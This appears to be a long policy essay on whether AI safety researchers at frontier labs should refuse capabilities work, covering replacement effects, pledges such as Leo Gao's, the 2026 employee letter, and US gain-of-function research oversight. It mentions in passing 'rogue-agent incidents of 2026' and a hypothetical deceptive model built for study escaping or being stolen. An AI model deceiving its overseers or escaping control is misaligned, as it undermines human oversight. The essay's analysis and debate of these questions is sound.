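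OpenAI's controls moved work away from the model that worried the company most, although OpenAI concluded that researchers will naturally find other uses for computing power when new controls arrive. Researchers who decline a dangerous project could bring a similar benefit if they, and the colleagues who might have replaced them, work on something less dangerous instead. The evidence is thin, because it covers only one week of computer use and doesn't show how much progress the researchers made with the other models.

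### When the safety work goes too

If a researcher declines a project and a colleague does all of it at 80% of the speed, the first year's harm and safety benefit both shrink by a fifth. Restraint then achieves less than it would if nobody took over the project, but a project that does more harm than good is still worth declining.

Refusing a project that does net harm can make things worse if the lab replaces the researcher's capabilities work more fully than her safety work. Suppose, on an invented scale that can compare the two, a project does 10 units of harm by advancing capabilities and 6 units of good by improving safety. The researcher declines it because it does 4 units of net harm. A product engineer then takes over and achieves 80% of the capability gain but only 30% of the safety gain. The project now does 8 units of harm and 1.8 units of good, so the net harm rises from 4 units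 to 6.2.

If a safety researcher declines to work on a method that makes a model more useful, someone else could easily develop it anyway, because the product team wants the method whether or not it helps safety. This is less likely when she declines to build a dangerous model for study. Nobody on the product team was going to build that model, so her refusal keeps it from being built, and she only has to decide whether the study is worth the risk.

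Some researchers think that safety staff must help build the systems they study. Their broader objection is that someone who defines capabilities work strictly enough and avoids it entirely will have no influence on how safe AI turns out to be.

One opponent agreed that avoiding capabilities work also means avoiding alignment work, and wanted less of both because slower progress would give society time to build other defences, such as laws on liability for harm done by algorithms. The two sides disagree less about how alignment research works than about whether a general slowdown is possible. If a slowdown isn't possible, giving up safety work is hard to justify.

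Gao's own work suggests that the loss from restraint can be smaller than this. He has roughly kept to his own rule for about five years at OpenAI while still studying RLHF. He studied how models learn to exploit the scores they are trained on, and avoided work on improving the method's general performance. He accepts that some safety work at the labs does more good than harm, though he thinks the average project probably doesn't. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has a lower opinion of the labs' safety work. He argues that their researchers choose problems that are easy to work on and avoid the hard ones. If so, the loss from restraint would be small.

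### Staying or leaving

Leaving the lab is the most complete form of restraint. People who want safety researchers to stay argue that their replacements would probably be slightly less skilled and much less worried about the risks, and that employees influence workplace culture. On this view, if large numbers of concerned researchers had quit earlier, the labs would have faced the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 with staff who cared little about safety, disclosed less, and put less effort into getting regulation passed. One defender of this view guessed that shaming researchers into quitting would slow AI by 1% and cut the field's awareness of risk by 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, but it is plausible that concerned staff provide a large part of the internal pressure for caution despite being a small part of the workforce.

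Some people think labs should keep a few safety-minded people on capabilities teams. Those teams will continue anyway, and an engineer who has lunch every day with someone worried about AI may take the worry more seriously. Staff on these teams can also see dangerous abilities emerge and warn outsiders. This argument is awkward for supporters of role limits, because a rule that keeps safety researchers off capabilities teams also removes the people most likely to object to what those teams do.

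People who favour leaving say this comparison is unfair because a researcher who quits can spend the same effort opposing the company from outside. They think that does more good once a company is beyond reform. They argue that a researcher who stays gives the company her talent and helps it look responsible, which makes it easier for the company to recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, raised a related worry when he closed the offices it hosted for safety researchers. He thought Anthropic planned to do a great deal of capabilities research to gain influence, then be more careful than others would have been. He did not think the plan was bound to fail, but it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he had little ability to judge their character.

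Staff may also influence the company less than it influences them. Friends, colleagues and salaries push a person towards the company's view, often without her noticing. Several senior safety researchers tried to change OpenAI from within, but left in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority.

Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI that spring and became one of its best-known critics. At least one supporter of leaving thinks he has done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. More recently, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary credited his departure with driving a surge of public anxiety about the risks. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower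 development, though she offers no evidence that he caused this.

Kokotajlo and Coxon had an audience partly because they had worked inside the companies they criticized. Their cases are better evidence for leaving at the right moment than for never joining. But theirs are the departures that people remember, and a researcher who leaves quietly may not get the same attention.

A role limit, under which a researcher stays but declines capabilities work, falls between these positions. She can still argue with her colleagues, so most of the reasons for staying apply, provided the rule doesn't cut her off from the capabilities teams. But she also still makes the company look responsible, so anyone who thinks that is the main harm will find a role limit inadequate.

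### Five hundred people in each field

Another defence of safety work at the labs is that the field is small enough for each new person to matter. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has argued that an extra person should add more to safety than to capabilities because safety is more neglected. A defender of the programme illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 people into each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The even split is deliberately pessimistic, since surveys of MATS alumni suggest that far fewer than half go into capabilities.

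Whether the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers matters depends on what safety is short of. If dangerous AI arrives after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, 10,000 capabilities researchers will reach that point in ten years. In that time, 1,000 safety researchers will complete 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. If each field gains 500 researchers, dangerous AI will arrive after about 9.5 years, but safety researchers will have completed almost 14,300 researcher-years. This change is clearly good if safety is mainly short of labour. In this simple model, the amount of safety work completed before dangerous AI arrives depends only on the ratio between the two fields.

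But some protections need time more than labour. Having 500 more people study alignment does not help legislators pass a law much faster, and researchers may have to watch how systems behave in use before they understand the problems. For these purposes, the extra people have left the world with nearly six months less time.

The example also assumes that the 500 new safety researchers do work that improves safety in the long run. Some critics think much alignment research keeps today's models reliable enough to sell without solving the problems that more powerful models will bring. Suppose 400 of the 500 do work of that kind, and it speeds up AI as much as ordinary capabilities work. There are then effectively 10,900 people working on capabilities and 1,100 on safety, a ratio of 9.9 to 1. Nearly all the improvement is gone, and danger arrives about ten months sooner than it would have without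 any of the newcomers.

Even if the ratio is the right measure, it rules out too few projects to help a researcher decide which to decline. At 10 to 1, a project that adds one researcher-year to safety could add almost ten to capabilities and still improve the ratio. One participant in the debate about MATS suggested that a typical new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, but said the figure could be ten. On either estimate, almost any honest safety project would be acceptable, perhaps including RLHF.

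The real balance at a lab may be less favourable than in the example. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Everything else used almost 16 times as much. Anthropic cautions that some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power, so safety's share of staff effort could be higher.

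The ratio argument is a good reason to train more safety researchers, but it does little to justify the capabilities work they do along the way. The speed of AI progress matters more when that progress is accelerating, because AI tools can help both safety and capabilities researchers while governments still need time to respond.

### When AI systems do the research

Limits on researchers achieve less if an AI system can do the work they refuse. Models are already good at carrying out research that someone else designed. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and check the results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

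Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains that at this level the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means it does large pieces under close direction. It did not work with complete autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

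OpenAI measured how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, need human help on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It used an automated classifier to judge the results. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

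Agents affect the value of restraint in two opposite ways. They make routine skill easier to replace. In the earlier example, if the colleague uses agents to work at 95% of the absent researcher's speed instead of 80%, her restraint removes half a point instead of two. But agents also give more influence to the people who direct them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who can tell which experiments are worth running now directs work that would once have needed a team, so her refusal may delay much more work than she could do herself. For now, restraint probably matters less for people who mainly write code and more for those who choose the direction of research.

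METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, Infobae reports, and estimated the overall pace at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the help came from models working as assistants. METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. People with the relevant judgement can therefore still withhold something the lab needs. But they would have less to withhold if fully autonomous work played a larger part, and METR saw signs that it soon would, The Indian Express reports.

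A rule about projects may also miss work that still depends on people. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. A safety researcher who stays off the pretraining team could still ease that bottleneck by approving the team's code. The rule would have to cover code review, as well as the work she gives to agents. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into categories such as building datasets and analysing experiments, but these categories describe the task and not its purpose. An agent may build the same dataset for a safety team or a capabilities team.

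## Role limits and personal pledges

A safety researcher's employer can write a rule against capabilities work into her job, she and her manager can agree on one, or she can decide on her own to turn down capabilities projects. These arrangements look much the same in an ordinary week. They differ when the lab wants to reassign her, because whoever set the rule can usually remove it.

An employer's rule covers everyone in a role and stays in force when a manager leaves. But executives can rewrite it, and it stops applying to a researcher when they move her to another role. An agreement with a manager can be tailored more closely to a researcher's work. For example, it might allow her to advise the pretraining team on safety tests but not on making training faster. The manager may leave, however, and the successor may not know about the agreement.

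A limit that a researcher sets for herself stays in place through any reorganisation, since only she can change it, but it gives her no power over the company. If the lab assigns her to capabilities work, she can refuse, negotiate or resign. If she refuses, the company may be free to dismiss her unless her contract protects the refusal.

### When a lab reassigns its safety staff

Aleksander Madry's move is one of the clearest documented cases of a safety researcher being reassigned to capabilities work. He ran OpenAI's preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from the company's models, until July 2024, when OpenAI gave him a job focused on AI reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI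 released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

OpenAI presented Madry's move from head of preparedness to a new project as a step up. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the project very important, and that a spokesperson said Madry would have a bigger role in the research organisation. Madry may have wanted the job, and the project may have involved safety work, but any limit attached to his old post would have stopped applying to him as soon as he moved.

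OpenAI has also broken up whole teams. In May 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, and moved the remaining members into its broader research (Fortune, 2024). A successor, the Mission Alignment team, lasted 16 months, according to the technology site TNW. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, sent its members to other divisions and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). Achiam and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had both left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

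TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are taking over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI adds that these people report to its head of safety. The team's last leader, Dylan Scandinaro, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which could well be safety research.

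A researcher whom a lab "folds into research" may keep running the same safety experiments under a new manager. TNW also gives an argument for these changes, that risk analysts do better work when they sit beside the engineers who build the models. But for many safety staff, the team boundary was their only role limit. Without it, they may answer to a manager whose success depends on how capable the next model is. These cases all come from OpenAI, so they don't show how other labs behave. Anthropic's large transfers in late 2026 moved staff towards safety.

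A lab could promise a researcher in writing that she will do only safety work. Labs rarely publish their employment terms, so outsiders can't easily tell how many people have such a promise, if anyone does. The promise would mean little unless it still applied after her team closed and someone other than a product manager decided what counts as safety work.

### Leo Gao's pledge

In 2026, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao proposed a four-part pledge for safety employees at the labs to sign.

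The only flat prohibition is on capabilities work, and Gao reads it broadly. He says it would have kept him from improving RLHF, helping to train the "helpful, honest, harmless" assistants that labs sell, or working on OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Many of his colleagues would call some of that safety research.

The signer takes on a project only if she judges beforehand that it will do more good than harm. This test applies even to work that the lab describes as safety research. A plan to train a deceptive model for study might satisfy the pledge's first clause, since it makes no model smarter, but still fail this test because of the harm that could follow if the model escaped or was stolen.

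The signer acknowledges that capabilities work, or safety work in name only, may bring faster promotion and more respect from colleagues, and she pledges to resist these incentives. Nobody else can check whether she does, but naming the pressure in advance gives her a better chance of recognising it when a flattering offer arrives.

**Contact with outside critics.** Gao added this clause after he first posted the idea. The signer keeps in touch with people who don't work at a frontier lab and whose views on safety she respects, so that they can criticise her projects and her explanation of why they help. This is the only clause that involves another person's judgement. But the labs' secrecy rules may prevent her from describing the project she most needs advice about.

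Gao has never formally taken the pledge, but he says he intends to keep working roughly in line with it, as he has for five years at OpenAI. He also says he had many opportunities to do the work he avoided. This is his own account, and he may be unusual, but it suggests that a frontier lab will sometimes employ a safety researcher on these terms for years without any written guarantee.

### Rival promises

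People responded to Gao's proposal with several alternatives. These differ most clearly in how they treat a project that helps both safety and capabilities, such as a year spent improving RLHF.

| Promise | May the signer spend a year improving RLHF? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's pledge | No, even if she expects it to do net good | Gives up good projects along with bad ones |
| Maximise impact, counting externalities as harm | Yes, if it is close to the best thing she could do | Relies on her own estimates |
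| Offset the harm by donation | Yes, if she pays enough to make up for it | Nobody knows the price |
| Refuse employment at frontier labs | Not at a frontier lab | Gives up access and influence inside |

The promise to maximise impact is less strict than Gao's promise about capabilities work and stricter about everything else. Gao's test permits a harmless project of little use, as long as it does slightly more good than harm. Someone who promised to maximise impact would have to drop that project for something better.

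People who refuse to work at the labs avoid having to judge their own work under pressure from a salary. Supporters of refusal don't see it as a replacement for pledges by people who already work there. They think both kinds of pledge work best when many people sign, because signers then know that their peers are worried enough to act differently.

Donation offsets are modeled on schemes in which people pay to cancel out their carbon emissions or the meat they eat. A lab employee would estimate the harm her work does by advancing capabilities and give enough money to safety causes to make up for it. Estimates of the right amount vary. One participant in the debate guessed that a unit of safety does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capability does harm, but that money buys safety so inefficiently that the right donation is on the order of a whole salary. Another, who put capabilities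 spending at about 1,000 times safety spending, thought 10% might be enough if everybody gave it, and hoped this would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1.

The second figure is right only if nearly all spending on capabilities goes on pay. If pay is a fifth of that spending and most of the rest goes on computers, staff who give away 10% of their pay move 2% of the total, and the ratio falls to about 50 to 1. That would still be a huge increase in money for safety, but much less than the second figure implies.

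Some people think no donation, however large, can make up for helping to build something that could kill everyone. There is also a problem when someone who works on alignment at a lab donates to similar alignment work. If her view of what helps is wrong, the donation fails for the same reason as the job. A better hedge would be to fund people who disagree with her, such as campaigners for tighter regulation.

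An offset also leaves a lab employee with a reason to keep earning, and so to keep doing whatever the company asks. One critic suggested a harsher version in which she gives almost everything she earns above about $100,000 to a charity she considers ineffective, so that she can't use the good her donations do as a reason to stay.

### What a fixed rule adds

A researcher who could judge every project correctly would do better without Gao's first clause. Suppose a lab offers her ten projects over her career, each with some capabilities externality, and their true net values on an invented scale are 5, 2, 1, −1, −2, −2, −4, −6, −7 and −8. With perfect judgement she takes the three good projects, for a total value of 8, while under a flat ban she takes none, for a total of 0.

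If she overrates every project by 3 units, because she likes the work and her manager wants it done, she also accepts the projects worth −1, −2 and −2, and her total falls to 3. If she overrates them by 5 units, she also accepts the project worth −4 and ends at −1, which is worse than the ban. So the case for a fixed rule depends on how large the bias is, which nobody has measured, and on how many of the projects labs offer are bad.

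A rule has other benefits that this arithmetic leaves out. It lets a researcher decide before anyone is waiting for an answer. A researcher who is known to do no capabilities work can decline a request in one sentence, whereas someone who weighs each case has to argue with her manager every time, and losing one argument is enough for her to end up doing the work. A rule also makes small exceptions easier to notice. Under case-by-case judgement, each project can be slightly worse than the last without any of them seeming like a change of policy.

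The standard objection to a ban on capabilities work is that people will do the same work under another name. A lab that wants a faster reward model can describe it as a tool for oversight, and a researcher who wants to build it has an incentive to agree. Gao's test for projects "billed as safety" is meant to catch this, but the same researcher applies the test. A written list of excluded topics would probably be harder to get around than the word "capabilities" alone, because someone who has told her friends that she won't improve RLHF will find it awkward to explain why she is doing so.

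### Promises that depend on other people

All these pledges bind a person regardless of what her peers do, and one person's restraint often does little to reduce capabilities work. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge that would take effect only once enough people had signed. Each signer would agree to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal does not specify K or N. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

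It would work as follows.

1. Organisers survey lab employees to learn whether they would sign any version, and what holds them back.
2. If there is enough interest, they open a secure website. Signers give their real names and prove where they work.
3. The site keeps the names secret and publishes only a running count for each lab, without identifying the lab.
4. If every lab reaches N, the site publishes the names and the stoppage begins. Signers may take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

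The threshold protects people from taking a risk alone, but it also lets the most reluctant lab block the pledge. If N is 50, and six labs have 200 signers each while the seventh has 49, 1,249 people have made the promise and nobody stops work. A lower N is easier to reach but slows the labs less. Leaving out a reluctant lab could let it take the lead. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs he or she trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders. If so, those labs would move ahead during a year's halt that left them out.

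Who signs matters as much as how many sign. Someone who already follows Gao's pledge could sign this one without changing her work. If safety researchers made up most of the 50 at each lab, the stoppage could begin on schedule while the pretraining teams kept working.

Signing also carries risks before any walkout. According to the proposal, there is probably no completely safe way to verify a work email address without the employer finding out. An employee on an H-1B visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* doubts that a large share of lab staff would give up unvested stock, which they receive only if they stay. An employer could also offer large bonuses to a few prominent signers, leaving the rest unsure whether anyone would still walk out. The proposal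 had not been put into practice when it was published, and its author hoped someone else would take it up.

The employees' letter that followed in July attracted far more signers by asking much less of them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could outrun anyone's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that research. The letter does not call for a slowdown now or limit any signer's work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that he used to wish big training wins were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. He could sign the letter and still keep looking for them.

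The number of signatures grew quickly. A 28 July copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324. An early count in thezvi compares the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
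|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are of all staff, including people in sales and law, so they understate support among researchers. Three companies would have comfortably met a threshold of N = 150 applied to every lab, but thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Signing required little sacrifice, partly because the employers approved. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing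 might do more harm than good but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panic. The letter is good evidence that many lab employees want governments to have the option of slowing AI, but much weaker evidence that they would give anything up for it. Gao, who also signed, commented that nobody is willing to stop alone.

### Whether pledges hold

The best recent test of a pledge in AI concerns weapons. In 2018 Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and its co-founder Shane Legg signed a public pledge, as did Jeff Dean of Google, later the company's chief scientist. They promised neither to take part in nor to "support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles of that year also ruled out weapons work, but the company removed that prohibition in February 2025. The Pentagon then pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use"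 of their models, and in April 2026 reporters learned that Google had signed a classified contract.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, describes his campaign of several months against the deal. He wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. They never gave him an answer. He also had lunch with Dean, who had already signed a court brief supporting Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign. The contract reportedly restricts the military less than OpenAI's does. Turner left on 9 June without another job, and he knew of only one colleague who also left over the deal.

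Turner's account is one-sided. He was campaigning against the contract, and the executives he criticises have not given their version of these conversations. He infers from the outcome that Dean never threatened to leave, since he expects such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Dean may have pushed hard in private and lost. Google's internal checks also seem to have had some effect, since it apparently dropped a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review. Dean left Google later that summer, and Turner welcomed this as keeping the pledge, but no public evidence ties the departure to the contract.

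Whether anyone broke the promise depends on what counts as "support". A signer could argue that selling the military a general-purpose model, under a contract that neither requires nor forbids autonomous weapons, does not count as supporting them. Turner thinks the deal appears to violate the pledge, and that signers who stay should publicly explain how staying is consistent with it or say they no longer hold it. The pledge required neither. It also did not specify what signers would do if their own employer supported such weapons, so each could decide afresh when the question arose, with their job at stake. Gao's version has an advantage because it concerns the signer's own work, so she can keep it whatever contracts her employer signs.

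Physicists tried a larger refusal in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences, some of them space-based, against nuclear missiles. In 1985 scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept research money from the programme. By mid-1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

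Any effect the boycott had on the programme's progress is hard to detect. The programme's managers said they had more applications from universities than they could fund, and most of the budget went to defence contractors and government laboratories, where few of the signers worked. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, but it was also worried about the deficit, arms control and the technical obstacles. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers would need a decade or more just to learn whether laser and particle-beam defences were feasible. The programme continued under its original name until 1993. The boycott probably had more effect by making experts' doubts public than by withholding their labour.

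The promise was also easier to keep than one a lab employee might make. A physicist who turned down missile-defence money could apply to another agency and stay in the same department, and many signers worked in fields with little relevance to the programme. A safety researcher at a frontier lab who refuses capabilities work is declining to take part in her employer's main business, and that employer pays her salary, owns the computers she needs and decides whether she keeps her job.

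## Oversight of dangerous research in the life sciences

Biologists who study dangerous pathogens face a firmer limit than a pledge, which binds only the person who makes it. The agencies that fund them can refuse a project, demand changes or stop it partway through. The United States has run some version of this system since 2012 and has revised it several times. It provides the longest available record of whether reviewers can catch dangerous experiments in time and how much their checks burden research.

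### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. Much of biology loosely fits that description, so officials use a narrower term, dual-use research of concern. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a federal advisory board defined it as research that can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" excludes material such as a virology textbook, which helps a would-be attacker only in a general way.

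Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is ordinary laboratory work in which a scientist alters a gene to find out what it does. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. In the best-known case, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu around 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

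Supporters of such work point out that viruses also change naturally. In 1997 a natural mutation let H5N1 pass directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong. Supporters argue that scientists who know which changes are dangerous might recognise them sooner in wild birds. Opponents answer that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) review both sides in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. Some critics think scientists could get many of the benefits by using less hazardous substitutes for the real pathogen. Virologists reply that substitutes often behave differently in the respects that matter, such as how infectious they are.

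*High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found broad agreement that the disputed research poses risks. It also found that this research has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but it found no broad agreement on how far the research has led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for COVID-19. The auditors' literature search turned up only 11 publications, including seven commentaries and just two research articles.

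### Two decades of policies

Before 2001, policy proposals mostly concerned pathogens and access to them, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 history. Few people proposed controlling knowledge. That changed with a 2004 report from the National Research Council, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It recommended reviewing "experiments of concern" before scientists carried them out.

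| Year | Document | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | Recommended review of seven kinds of experiment, with no legal force |
| 2012 | Federal policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies had to look for such research among the projects they funded, using a list of 15 pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | Institutional policy on dual-use research of concern | Universities and other institutions had to review it too |
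| 2017 | Framework for enhanced pathogens | Officials at department level reviewed proposals expected to create, transfer or use pathogens strengthened in ways that could cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | Merged policy | Put both kinds of research under a single set of rules |
| 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaced the list of pathogens with a judgement of risk |

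In autumn 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It lifted the pause only when the 2017 framework was ready.

In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss how they would apply the 2024 policy. The participants supported its aims, but found the text ambiguous and complained that it gave them new duties without funding. Some said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected two universities with the same rules to reach different decisions about similar projects. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement.

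The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then began suspending grants. In June 2025 it gave researchers 13 days to report any further projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The permanent rules followed a year later.

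### One proposal under the 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a test with two parts. The project must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- a biological agent that does more harm
- an agent that disrupts immunity or defeats a vaccine
- an agent that resists treatment or escapes detection
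- an agent that is more stable, spreads better or is easier to disseminate
- an agent that infects different hosts or tissues
- a human, animal or plant population that is more susceptible to the agent
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that the health system cannot handle. Agencies may not fund a project that meets both parts. If a project merely has the potential to lead to one of these outcomes, the policy classes it as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review.

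Suppose a virologist at a state university wants to learn which mutations would help a bird flu virus spread between mammals. If she plans to produce such a virus, no federal agency may fund the work. She redesigns the study around a weakened strain, but can't rule out that one of the mutations would make it spread better. Her new proposal would go through the following steps.

1. Before applying, she decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to her answer in writing.
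2. Her university's review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project, works with her on a first analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
3. The funding agency checks her attestation. If it is interested in the project, it asks her and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it can't become dangerous gain-of-function research, and add safeguards such as limits on who may enter the laboratory.
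4. An independent third-party review body, which serves the whole government, studies the file. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. The agency then decides.
5. If she gets the money, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.
6. If the risk grows, she must stop and report it. If the work may now count as dangerous gain-of-function research, she must halt immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

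An investigator who wrongly answers "no" at the first step avoids nearly all the later steps unless the agency notices. The review body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Even at the full rate, someone who made one false attestation a year for three years would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of escaping every audit. Most life scientists never work with dangerous pathogens, so the body would have to read many harmless files to find a false attestation.

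A violator may lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funds for up to five years. An agency may also treat an employee's violation as the university's. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that false certifications may lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly. Researchers can also lose funding for failing to recognise dangerous research they hadn't anticipated. Because the definitions are so vague, a cautious virologist might report far too much or choose another subject.

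### Money, computers and missed dates

The ban covers only federal funding. A company that takes no federal money may still carry out the banned experiments, although the government encourages it to set up its own review and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. A university that receives federal life sciences funds must look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping it would take a new law. Participants in the 2024 workshop had worried that a rule tied to federal grants would drive research to places with less oversight.

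Purely computational research is also exempt, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. A scientist may design a novel pathogen on a computer, and the policy applies only once a proposal includes plans to make it. The exemption has a practical basis, because a rule against modelling could cover a large part of modern biology, but it leaves the design stage unregulated as software makes design easier. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology with AI.

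The third-party body may be less independent than its name suggests. Federal agencies set it up, government officials may sit on it alongside outside experts, and an agency doesn't have to follow its recommendation. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which makes it more open than earlier reviewers were.

The agencies had 90 days to create the body and 120 to give institutions guidance. Counted from the policy's date of 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026. By late November, neither the guidance nor the body's membership appeared to be public, though either may have existed without an announcement. The policy also allows each agency 180 days for its own implementation guidance, which would run into January 2027.

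A delay prolongs the wait for researchers whose work is already on hold. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, paused projects stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements. The general suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. A project that NIH stopped in June 2025 could therefore have waited 17 months for a decision on whether it was dangerous.

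### The argument over the ban

The government believes some experiments are too dangerous to be worth doing under any conditions, and that taxpayers shouldn't fund them. In the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announcement, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the policy replaced "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". Officials also argue that one standard for every agency is easier to follow than several overlapping policies, and that an outside review body will help restore public trust.

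Some scientists welcome the ban, including Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the bird flu experiments. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he traces most of the ban's seven categories to the Fink report. He also approves of review for borderline projects, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might try.

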